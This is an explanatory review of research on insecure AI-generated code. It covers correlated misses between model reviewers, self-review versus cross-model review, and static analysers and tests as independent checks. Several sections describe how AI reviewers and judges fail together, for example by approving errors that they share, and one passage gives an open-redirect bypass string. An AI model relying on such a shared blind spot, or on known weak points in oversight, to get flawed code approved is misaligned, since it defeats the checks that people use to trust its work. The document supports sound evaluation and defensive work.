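A model can write a flawed line of code and, moments later, explain what is wrong with it. This may be because of how models learn, though no experiment has confirmed this explanation.

Public repositories and tutorials contain many C functions that allocate memory for n integers without checking for overflow. Security articles, vulnerability reports and review comments quote the same line and warn about the overflow. Suppose that 90% of the functions in the corpus omit the check, and that 80% of the articles that quote such a line mention the danger. A model that matched both frequencies would omit the check 90% of the time when asked for a function, but would flag the flaw in its own code 80% of the time when asked for a review, because the request determines which kind of text its answer resembles.

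The same reasoning would explain some of the false alarms. People seldom publish security reviews of code with no flaws, so most text in which someone asks whether code is vulnerable goes on to say that it is. A model trained on such text would lean towards "yes" regardless of the code.

*SPLASH* (2026) proposes a similar account, in which the model's security knowledge is inactive while it writes code and a request for review activates it. The paper's detector has a model read a finished program twice, once with instructions to review its security and once with instructions to review its style, and records how likely the model would be to reproduce each token. If the probability of an unguarded `malloc` call is 0.8 under the style instructions and 0.2 under the security instructions, the difference of the logarithms, log 0.8 − log 0.2, is about 1.4. A high value marks suspicious code. A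 missing check also produces a high value, because under the security instructions the model gives a high probability to the check and a low probability to the line that appears in its place.

A general reminder to follow security best practices raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of safe code from 42% to 68% in Sun and colleagues' projects with unsafe examples. This fits the idea that a few words about security move the model towards more careful text. But Blain and Noiseux's reminder barely helped, and it made no real difference to memory allocation, even though the same models recognised most of those flaws afterwards.

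*SecReason* (2026) found that reasoning models often write insecure programs even when their reasoning mentions security. In those cases, between 5.4% and 61.1% of the working programs failed security tests. In one example, the model reviewed its own draft and still did not add a check that was missing.

A simpler explanation may account for part of the difference between writing and reviewing. A model writes from left to right, so it has to add a check before it has written the line that the check protects. A reviewing model has the whole program in view, along with a question that suggests something is wrong. The agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment gave a different explanation, that they had followed similar code nearby. A model's explanation is also generated text, and this one is easy to generate while the similar file is still in the conversation. But the experiment supports it,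 since the agents wrote safer code when the nearby code was safe.

One could test the main explanation by training two copies of a model, one on the full corpus and one on the same corpus without the security articles and review comments. If the explanation is right, the second copy should write about as many flaws as the first but recognise far fewer of them.

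## Does a second model trained on the same public code miss the same flaws?

Models from different companies miss many of the same flaws. Only one review experiment reports which errors each of two models missed, and their misses coincided more often than chance would produce, with a correlation of about 0.3. How much a second model adds depends at least as much on how good it is as on how different it is from the first. None of the experiments chose flaws by how common they are in public code, so applying these results to SQL queries built by joining strings, fixed salts or deprecated calls is still an inference.

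### The chance that both reviewers miss

Suppose one reviewer misses a share a of all flaws and another misses a share b. For each flaw, let X be 1 if the first reviewer misses it and 0 if not, and let Y record the same for the other reviewer. The average of X is a, the average of Y is b, and the average of the product XY is the share of flaws that both miss. A variable that equals 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(a(1−a)), so the correlation between the misses is

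r = (share both miss − ab) / √(a(1−a)b(1−b))

Rearranging gives

share both miss = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

If both reviewers miss 30% of flaws, ab is 9% and the square root is 0.21:

| Correlation r | Flaws both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

A team that multiplies the two models' miss rates expects 9 flaws in 100 to get past both. If the misses are correlated at r = 0.5, almost 20 get through, and the second model catches only half as many of the first model's misses as the team expected.

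When the two miss rates differ, r cannot reach 1. If one reviewer misses 10% of flaws and the other misses 30%, the flaws they both miss can make up at most 10% of the total, so r can be at most about 0.51. At that value the weaker reviewer catches nothing that the stronger one missed, although 0.51 sounds like a moderate correlation.

### A writer that avoids the well-known flaws

The formula assumes a fixed set of flaws, but the model that writes the code determines which flaws reach the reviewer. A hypothetical reviewer might miss 10% of well-known flaws, such as SQL queries built by joining strings, and 80% of flaws that few people have written about. It would miss 45% on a test with equal numbers of each.

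Now suppose the writer also avoids most of the well-known flaws. Given 1,000 chances to make each kind of flaw, it makes 50 well-known ones and 200 little-discussed ones, a 20/80 mix. The reviewer misses 5 of the 50 and 160 of the 200, or 66% overall. It still misses the same share of each kind, but a benchmark with an even mix would make it look much better at reviewing this writer's code than it is.

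Ghanem writes this effect as a formula, following a 1985 model by the software reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee. Let w(x) be the probability that the writer makes a flaw in situation x, and m(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it. The share of situations in which the writer makes a flaw and the reviewer misses it is the product of the averages of w and m, plus their covariance. In the example, the averages are 12.5% and 45%, which gives a product of 5.6%. The true share is higher, at 165 of 2,000 situations (8.25%), because the writer makes the most flaws where the reviewer is most likely to miss them.

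Ghanem also proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from another source. A ratio of 1 means independence, and the example gives 66/45, or about 1.5. He expects ratios above 1 when the writer and reviewer share training data or a model family, but says nobody has tested this across the roles of writing, defending and attacking code.

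The same arithmetic applies to two reviewers. If both have the invented miss rates and decide independently within each kind of flaw, they both miss the same 32.5% of flaws in an even mix, compared with 20.3% if their misses were independent overall. Their misses correlate at r ≈ 0.5 only because the same flaws are hard for both, which could be due to shared training data or to the flaws themselves.

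Selection can also help the reviewer. An agent that copies code with a missing check from a neighbouring file makes a mistake it might otherwise have avoided, and a reviewer with the same knowledge has a good chance of noticing it. This may partly explain why the agents that Sun and colleagues tested could name about 70% of their own memory errors when asked.

### Are writer and reviewer two samples from one source?

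Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argued that AI review of AI code is circular. A writer and reviewer from the same model family share an architecture, a training corpus and the signals that shaped their later training. Combining two judges reduces errors only if they fail independently, and he describes this pair as "two samples from the same prior". Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. He concludes that the two together miss flaws at nearly the same rate as either model alone.

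By the formula, that conclusion holds only if r is close to 1, and shared training data alone doesn't guarantee that. Writing a function and reviewing one are different tasks, and a model often flags flaws in code it has just written. Even two reviews of the same code by the same model differ. The question is how large r is for each kind of flaw.

Zietsman ran three small experiments, each using five Python functions, with one planted bug and five reviews per function. In the first, the bugs were textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step too soon or a wrong leap-year rule. Claude reviewed code it had written and found every bug in every review. Zietsman accepts that this result did not confirm his hypothesis.

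The second experiment used bugs that are wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude's detection rate was 100% for three of them, 80% for an error about share dilution and 0% for one about interest rates. The interest rate function interpolated linearly between known rates, whereas bond markets interpolate their logarithms. In all five reviews of that function, Claude criticized something else and called the calculation correct. In an earlier run, comments in the code had stated the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with its comments. The experimenter then removed those comments.

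For the third experiment he used four reviewers. The figures are the number of reviews, out of five, that found the bug:

| Function with the bug | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit of a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
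| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex come from different companies and had identical results. Amazon Q runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet it missed the ship's number that Claude Sonnet 4.6 always caught. In this small sample, whether two reviewers used models from the same company poorly predicted which bugs both would miss.

The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft, and all five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped times as the official rule. A code-writing model that also had the two times reversed would produce this bug, and Claude's review would confirm it, which is the case Zietsman has in mind. Adding Gemini as a reviewer would catch this bug, but no reviewer in the panel caught the medical coding error.

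He attributes such misses to conventions that are absent from the training data. Nobody checked the corpora, and the medical rule appears in published guidelines, so some of the models may well have seen it without learning to apply it. The planted bugs also can't show a selection effect, because they weren't mistakes the writer made naturally. But the contrast between the experiments suggests that a shared origin matters most for rules that public text rarely explains. SQL injection is the opposite case, since public code contains many examples of the flaw and many warnings about it.

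### Programmers in 1986 and coding agents in 2026

Engineers worried about shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. This works well if the versions rarely fail together.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

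These programmers had taken similar courses and worked from the same specification, but they didn't share a training corpus the way language models do. So two models failing on the same input isn't by itself evidence that both learned the error from GitHub.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On 429 of a million random inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

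Most of the shared failures involved checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the launch conditions require. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough to contain them. Such a program would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6.

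The overlap in failures persisted across tools and languages. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs made with the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs made with different tools.

Ron and colleagues still found that voting helped. Taking the majority answer from every possible group of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and any two better programs can outvote it. Voting corrects mistakes that only one program in a group makes, but the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs because two of their three programs were wrong on the same inputs.

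Skill mattered here too. None of the 11 programs made with OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so a team using any one of them would have done as well as the 68% of voting groups that never failed, and better than the rest.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that majority voting among five generated programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Combining different models made the failures less alike, though still far from independent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style.

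### Wrong answers that models share

Larger studies of shared errors use multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

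These percentages leave out every question that at least one model answered correctly, so they are not values of r, which depends on how often the models are wrong on the same question. But they matter for review, because a reviewer that would have made the same mistake is likely to approve it. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the error.

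Pairs of models from the same company agreed on errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often, after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One explanation is that strong models make few easy mistakes, so their remaining errors come from problems that are hard for all of them, like the little-discussed flaws in the selection example.

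Accuracy complicates any measure of agreement. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time give both-right or both-wrong results on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that subtracts this chance agreement:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

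If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. When both have the same error rate, k equals r in the joint-miss formula. Goel and colleagues refine the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account.

Researchers had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as 71% correct and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct, although Qwen2.5 7B was right on 41% of the multiple-choice versions and Llama on 51%. Similarity and score were still correlated after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

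Models' errors can be highly correlated without a shared blind spot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, where the error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief, because both would be off by 0.5 in the same direction each time. Unpredictable events alone can therefore produce much of the reported correlation.

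### Two models review each other's solutions

The cleanest comparison of self-review with cross-model review is *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming competition problems published after both models' training cutoffs. Each model wrote a solution to every problem, then reviewed its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return a final program, which hidden tests checked for correctness.

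| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

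Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but GPT-5.5 achieved most of that gain by reviewing its own drafts. Claude fixed five more drafts than GPT-5.5 did, a difference that chance could easily produce in a set of 33. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three that had failed and broke 13 that had worked. In one case, it replaced a correct method for finding a moving median with one that failed the tests.

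GPT-5.5 fixed 64% of its own failed drafts and 30% of Claude's, while Claude fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's and 30% of its own. If the main obstacle were that a model can't detect its own errors, GPT-5.5 should have done better on Claude's drafts than on its own. Both reviewers did worse on Claude's failures, as one would expect if the stronger writer had already avoided the mistakes that are easy to spot. Claude had only ten failed drafts, but the gap between its two rates is unlikely to be chance. Some of GPT-5.5's failures were also trivial to repair. In one, Claude only had to remove formatting marks that kept the test program from reading the answer.

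Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's code and leaving Claude's code unreviewed. They note that their design can't separate the effect of the models' roles from that of the gap in ability. Ability alone explains the results well. Claude without a reviewer had a higher pass rate than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost per problem ($0.23 against $0.44). The instructions may also account for part of the harm from GPT-5.5's reviews, since a reviewer that must always return a program has more opportunity to rewrite a good one.

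### Planted errors and shared misses

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) recorded which errors each reviewer found, so the results can be used in the joint-miss formula. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Models reviewed the pieces in fresh sessions, and a program matched their findings to the 150 planted errors.

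In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of 150 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, or 41.2% of the 85 that at least one of them found. Both missed the other 65. With miss rates of 62.7% and 57.3%, they would both have missed about 54 if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31. Two better reviewers with the same correlation and a 30% miss rate each would both miss 15.5% of errors, compared with 9% if their misses were independent.

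Two reviews by different models found more than two by Claude:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4, on 29 pieces | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 29 pieces | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

A Claude review paired with a GPT-5.4 review found more errors than two Claude reviews or two GPT-5.4 reviews, but only the gain over two Claude reviews was statistically significant. GPT-5.4 found more errors per review than Claude, whose three runs found 56, 37 and 29, so the mixed pair benefits from a more productive reviewer as well as a different one. Repeated Claude reviews shared 52% of their findings on average, while Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%, so changing the model only modestly changed which errors were found.

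The matching program may have exaggerated the mixed pair's lead. It looked for keywords from the Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English, so the program may not have counted some errors that Claude found. Song discloses this, and also that a finding on the right line could count even if it described the wrong problem.

Only a third of the errors were in code. On code, the fresh Claude session had the highest F-score (40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4), while the other companies' models did better on the tutorials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight reviewer from another company, was no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work.

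Different training can also create false alarms. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from other companies' models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. Song did not check the classification by hand, but one would expect this mistake from a reviewer trained before `torch.linalg.lstsq` was added to PyTorch.

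Kumar and colleagues provide broader but weaker evidence. All five of their reviewers reported something in 55 of the 150 samples, and none reported anything in 19, which Kumar and colleagues call a shared blind spot. But some of the real pull requests may have contained code that was already repaired, in which case reporting nothing would have been correct.

They also conclude that combining two models makes review worse, but their numbers can't support that. They define a combination as everything that either model found, yet report a recall of 22.6% for Claude Haiku with Claude Sonnet, below the 29.3% for Haiku alone. Adding a second model's findings can't remove correct ones from the list, so the calculation must have measured something other than the combination they defined.

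Kumar and colleagues' set is the only one in these comparisons that includes several flaws known to be common in public code, such as SQL injection and hard-coded passwords. Four of their five models had the same recall on security flaws, 69.6%, and the fifth had 71.1%. These figures suggest that the models found and missed the same samples, but the paper doesn't list the misses by flaw. The other review experiments used competition errors or planted bugs, chosen without regard to how often they occur on GitHub.

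### When a different reviewer helps and when a better one does

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human review of routine changes. He concedes that a model family may fail to flag the patterns it tends to write, so he proposes that several agents, possibly built on different models, must all approve a change before it is merged. His own replication of the 1986 experiment is a reason for caution about this safeguard, because programs from different tools shared many failures.

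Requiring both reviewers to approve a change also increases false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 16% of sound changes, at least one objects to 29% when their errors are independent and to about 23% when the errors are correlated at r = 0.5. Correlation therefore reduces both the additional flaws a second reviewer catches and the additional false alarms it raises.

An invented example shows how skill and difference trade off. The first reviewer misses 30% of flaws, and the team can choose who reads the code after it:

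| Second reviewer | Its own miss rate | r | Flaws both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new session | 30% | 0.6 | 21.6% |
| Different but weaker model | 50% | 0.2 | 19.6% |
| Different and stronger model | 15% | 0.5 | 12.7% |

A second review by the weaker model helps slightly more than a repeat by the original model, because the two models' misses have a low correlation. But the stronger model alone would miss 15% of the flaws, fewer than either pair. Adding the original model to the stronger one would lower that by only 2.3 points.

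The competition review results are consistent with skill explaining the gain. The stronger model improved the weaker model's drafts, the weaker model made the stronger model's drafts worse, and the stronger model did best alone. Zietsman cites a similar finding from February 2026 by Pappu and colleagues, in which mixed teams of agents did up to 37.6% worse than their best member, even after the researchers told them which member was best.

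Using two different models helps when they are about equally good reviewers and miss different flaws. Gemini's knowledge of the fuel rule is a clear example, although it involves only one planted bug. For deprecated functions, the difference that matters is probably the training cutoff, though nobody has tested this. Two models trained before a deprecation would both miss it, whichever companies made them, while a newer model from either company could catch it.

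A different or more skilled reviewing model doesn't help much when the code lacks the information a reviewer needs. For example, no reviewer can tell from an isolated C function whether an attacker controls the value of n. Two models will tend to guess the same way, and their errors are then correlated because of the missing information, not because of shared training data.

A model can also check its own work by writing it in two different languages. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had one model translate a task into a formal specification, a precise logical description of what a program should do. For one task, 8 of 30 attempts made the same mistake and only 5 were right, so a vote would have chosen the mistake. They instead had the model write the specification in two specially built languages with different structures,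 and accepted it only when a solver proved the two versions equivalent. On one benchmark, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 42.9% over the best alternative, and on another by 12.0%. Splitting the material at random into two languages was unreliable because the same error could appear in both.

The missing experiment for common insecure patterns would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could collect flaws that one model wrote, add flaws of the same types from other sources, and have them checked by the model that wrote the first set, a model from another company, and a second run of the stronger reviewer. That would give Ghanem's ratio for each type of flaw and separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more skilled one. About 30 flaws of a type would usually be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero, but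 detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take about 200.

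## Which checks do not depend on what the model has learned?

Static analysers, test runs, compiler warnings and package databases work the same way whatever code a model learned from, but none of them covers all three kinds of flaw. Analysers are best at finding insecure calls that can be identified by name. Test runs that attack the program expose only the flaws somebody thought to test for. Warnings and databases catch deprecated functions and vulnerable library versions, including those announced after a model's training cutoff. A general request for secure code, by contrast, can draw only on what the model has already learned.

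### Why six analysers missed 88 of 90 flaws

Blain and Noiseux compared their solver with six static analysers on an early set of 250 generated programs. The solver found a harmful value in 90 of them. The six tools together missed 88 of those 90 (97.8%), and CodeQL found none. Semgrep flagged the other two only because they also used `strcat`, a risky C function for joining text, and did not detect the overflow.

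Of the 90 programs, 68 were in C, where the typical flaw is `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` with no check on n. CodeQL looks for a path from a source, where outsiders' data enters the program, to a sink, where that data can do harm. If a function simply receives n from its caller, CodeQL finds no source and reports nothing. The solver needs no source because it lets n take any value, so part of the 97.8% reflects its stricter standard. A team could write a rule that flags every such line, but it would have to read an alert for each harmless line too.

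The other 22 programs were in Python, whose ordinary integers grow as needed instead of overflowing, so it is unclear what overflow the solver could have proved in them.

We can infer little from this result about SQL injection or weak hashes. In the web shop's flawed query, both the source (the search box) and the sink (the database call) are visible. MD5 is even easier to detect, because a tool only has to recognise a name. Bandit flagged both patterns in the functions that Xia and Alalfi screened, and CryptoGuard caught most of the cryptographic misuses in the OWASP collection with few false alarms.

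Blain and Noiseux's own counts are less encouraging, though. COBALT reported another 72 flaws by matching patterns, without a proof, and the counts imply that Semgrep and Bandit flagged only nine of those. The paper does not describe any manual check of whether the 72 were real.

### An independent comparison

A better test compares the tools with human judgment. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) used 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written and then revised after criticising its own drafts. Each task was prone to one class of weakness. One reviewer read every program and a second read a tenth of them, with very high agreement (kappa 0.94). The reviewers found the expected flaw in 39% of the programs.

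| Tool | Flawed programs found | Reports that were right | Sound programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | about 11% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | about 32% |
| Both tools agree | 30% | 76% | about 6% |
| Either tool reports | about 58% | about 50% | about 37% |

The figures marked "about" follow from the others. The reviewers labelled only the expected flaw, so some reports counted as wrong may describe a different, real flaw.

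Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure, almost the same share as the reviewers (61%), but its results matched theirs on only 65% of the programs. CodeQL's results matched on 61%, the same as a tool that never reported anything. A study that uses one of these tools to measure a model's flaw rate can therefore get roughly the right total while misclassifying many of the programs.

Running both tools finds only slightly more flaws than running Semgrep alone. Together they miss about 42% of the flaws, compared with 30% if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.49, higher than the 0.31 between Claude and GPT-5.4 on Song's planted errors. Neither tool learned from public code, so reviewers can miss the same flaws without sharing training data.

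No tool flagged one program that restricted redirects to example.com by checking the beginning of the address. An address that starts with `example.com@evil.com` may pass this check, but a browser treats everything before the @ as a user name and goes to evil.com. GPT-4o had repeatedly offered this code as secure, but it found and fixed the problem when the prompt mentioned open redirects.

General-purpose tools also have trouble with cryptography. CodeQL raised two alerts on the 56 Rust programs that compiled for Elsayed and colleagues, and both were false:

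```rust
// flagged, but sound: random bytes replace the zeros
let mut nonce = [0u8; 12];
OsRng.fill_bytes(&mut nonce);
```

CodeQL treated the zeros as a hard-coded nonce and did not follow the next line, which overwrites them. The researchers' own analyser, which has nine rules for Rust cryptography, does follow it. On 20 test cases translated from a Java benchmark, it found 14 of 18 misuses and flagged neither of the two sound programs. It missed keys that reached the cipher indirectly, for example through another variable. People have to write such rules for each language and library, and the rules cover only the mistakes their writers anticipated.

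### Running the code

A test that attacks the program can find a vulnerability without recognising the insecure line. To test for path traversal, Sun and colleagues requested forbidden files using plain paths, encoded and doubly encoded paths, paths with backslashes and absolute paths. Other tests inspected the program's stored data and failed it if passwords were in plain text or used a weak hash. Attack tests can therefore catch outdated cryptography, but only if they inspect the stored data, because logging in works just as well with MD5.

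Memory errors need a different tool, because a program can write past the end of its memory and keep running without any visible error. AddressSanitizer, which comes with common C compilers, surrounds each reserved block with memory that the program should never touch, and stops the program if it does. Blain and Noiseux used it to confirm memory faults in generated code. However, AddressSanitizer reports nothing if the tests only use inputs that keep the program within its memory.

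A passing test is weak evidence unless it has been shown to fail when the flaw is present. When one of their revised tests never found anything, Sun and colleagues added the flaw it was meant to detect to a program by hand and ran the test again. One flaw can also keep a test from detecting another. In one application, the test for badly protected data did not trigger because a missing permission check already exposed the same data.

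Running attacks against code can find flaws that static analysers miss. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three collections of vulnerable or risky code. The tools raised no alert on 654 files. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, flagged 394 possible flaws in 235 of those. The same model, with different instructions, then wrote attacks and ran them in isolated containers. It confirmed a flaw in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files with no alerts.

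That share would probably be lower in everyday code. One collection of deliberately risky scripts supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws, and in a hand-written security benchmark the attacks confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws. On the other hand, nobody attacked the 419 files in which the model flagged nothing. The procedure is only partly independent of training, because the model chose what to attack and how, although running the code settled each case.

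The confirmed flaws include nine cases of password hashing that is too easy to crack (CWE-916). Bandit flags MD5, so these programs probably used hashes that are not considered broken, such as a single round of SHA-256. Analysers are much better at spotting a broken algorithm than a sound one used for the wrong purpose.

The static analysis took 77 seconds for all 1,355 files, while the two model stages took almost 29 hours. Pourleyli and colleagues recommend attacking only selected candidates.

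Tests can also record rules that a model doesn't know. Zietsman wrote executable specifications for his planted bugs, each giving a starting situation, an action and the required result. They caught every bug, including the medical coding error that all four reviewing models missed. This was an easy test, because he already knew where the bugs were. But a specification that states a jet's required fuel reserve catches swapped reserve times, whichever rule the model has learned.

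### Deprecation warnings and package databases

A deprecation warning comes from the installed library, so it can be newer than the model's training data. Calling `torch.lstsq` gives a warning on PyTorch 1.9 to 1.12 and an error on later versions. The warning helps only if a test reaches that line and a person or agent reads the output. Python hides many deprecation warnings by default when they come from imported files. A team can run its tests with `-W error`, which turns warnings into errors, so a deprecated call fails the test run.

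Compilers for Java and C can report calls to functions marked as deprecated without running the code. Some linters, which check source code for questionable patterns, do the same for Python. Ruff, for instance, has rules for names that NumPy 2.0 removed. An outdated linter may miss newer removals.

Compilers also reject calls to functions that don't exist, which is why many of Elsayed and colleagues' Rust programs failed to compile. Their analyser had a rule for cryptographic interfaces that the library had removed, but it found no uses of them in the 56 programs that compiled, presumably because the compiler had already rejected any program that used one.

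Tools such as pip-audit compare the library versions a Python project uses with a database of published vulnerabilities. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' study, one model specified version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library, which has seven CVEs. These tools would flag that version whether or not the model had learned of the CVEs. They can't check code that somebody copied into the project by hand.

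These warnings do little to catch insecure code that uses current libraries. Hashing with a fixed salt and building a SQL query by joining strings are both legal uses of supported functions. Python still supports MD5, so hashing a password with it produces no warning.

### Asking for secure code

The effect of a security instruction ranges from almost nothing to a large gain. Blain and Noiseux's instruction, which named integer overflow, lowered the share of flawed programs by only four points, or ten programs out of 250, which could be chance. Mistral Large improved by 12 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not change, and Llama 3.3 got slightly worse.

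Sun and colleagues added a vaguer sentence: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." With it, all three agents wrote substantially more web applications that worked and withstood the attacks when no other application was in the folder. In the C and C++ projects, the same sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42% to 68% with unsafe examples nearby, and from 91% to 100% with safe ones.

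At least three things differ between the experiments:

- **Models.** Blain and Noiseux tested older models that answered once. Sun and colleagues tested 2026 agents that could read files, run their code and revise it.
- **Tasks.** A short C function gives no hint of who controls n. A web application has visitors and a detailed specification, so a reminder about common vulnerabilities points to familiar attacks.
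- **Measures.** The solver flags an allocation if any value of n is harmful, while an attack test counts only flaws that an attacker can trigger through the running program.

Nobody has varied these one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The choice of measure alone can reverse a result. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) tested ten models on C and C++ with and without a security-focused system prompt. It reports that the prompt reduced the number of weakness classes that CodeQL found from 37 to 29 but raised the number that Snyk Code found from 10 to 12.

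A security instruction can also break working code. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 solved 48 tasks five times each under two prompts:

| Prompt | Works | Secure | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the code does what the task says | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Make the code both functional and secure | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |

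The gain in security and the loss in function almost cancelled out, leaving only three more programs out of 240 that were both secure and working. Sun and colleagues' web tests would catch such a loss, because a program had to work to count. Their C and C++ tests checked only that the project built and did not crash on one input, so a program that wrongly rejected valid files could still pass. Some of the rise from 42% to 68% may therefore have come with a loss of function that the tests missed.

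More specific prompts can supply knowledge from outside the model. One of Elsayed and colleagues' prompts named the exact functions for creating keys and nonces. All ten of the AES programs GPT-4o wrote with this prompt compiled, in two separate runs, but the prompt did worse than a plain request across all models and ciphers. For deprecated functions, naming the replacement in the prompt might help a model that has never seen it, whereas a general request to be careful is unlikely to.

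### Feeding the findings back to the model

A team can give the model a checking tool's findings instead of a general warning. *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback* (2026) describes a typical loop for C. A model writes a program, which goes through a compiler, a tool that searches for inputs that break the program, and CodeQL. Any error messages go back to the model, which gets up to three attempts.

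The measured gains are modest and often hard to trust. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of such techniques, notes that the tool that supplied the feedback usually also graded the result. In one study it covers, the best model cleared 39 of 44 alerts, but this doesn't show that the code became secure. The review also cites evidence that judging code by static analysers alone overstates its security by 7 to 21 times, and that 37–60% of the programs they passed as secure did not work. Models mostly kept code working when the system accepted only revisions that also passed tests.

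*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Stiévenart, 2026) tested a system that rolls back generated code when a static analyser raises an alert, then inserts the finding as a comment or in the user's message. The experiment covered three models and three Python benchmarks, and used each benchmark's own tests to grade security. On one benchmark, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the system had few findings to give the model. This could be a selection effect, since a model that already avoids well-known insecure patterns would be left with flaws that analysers have no rule for.

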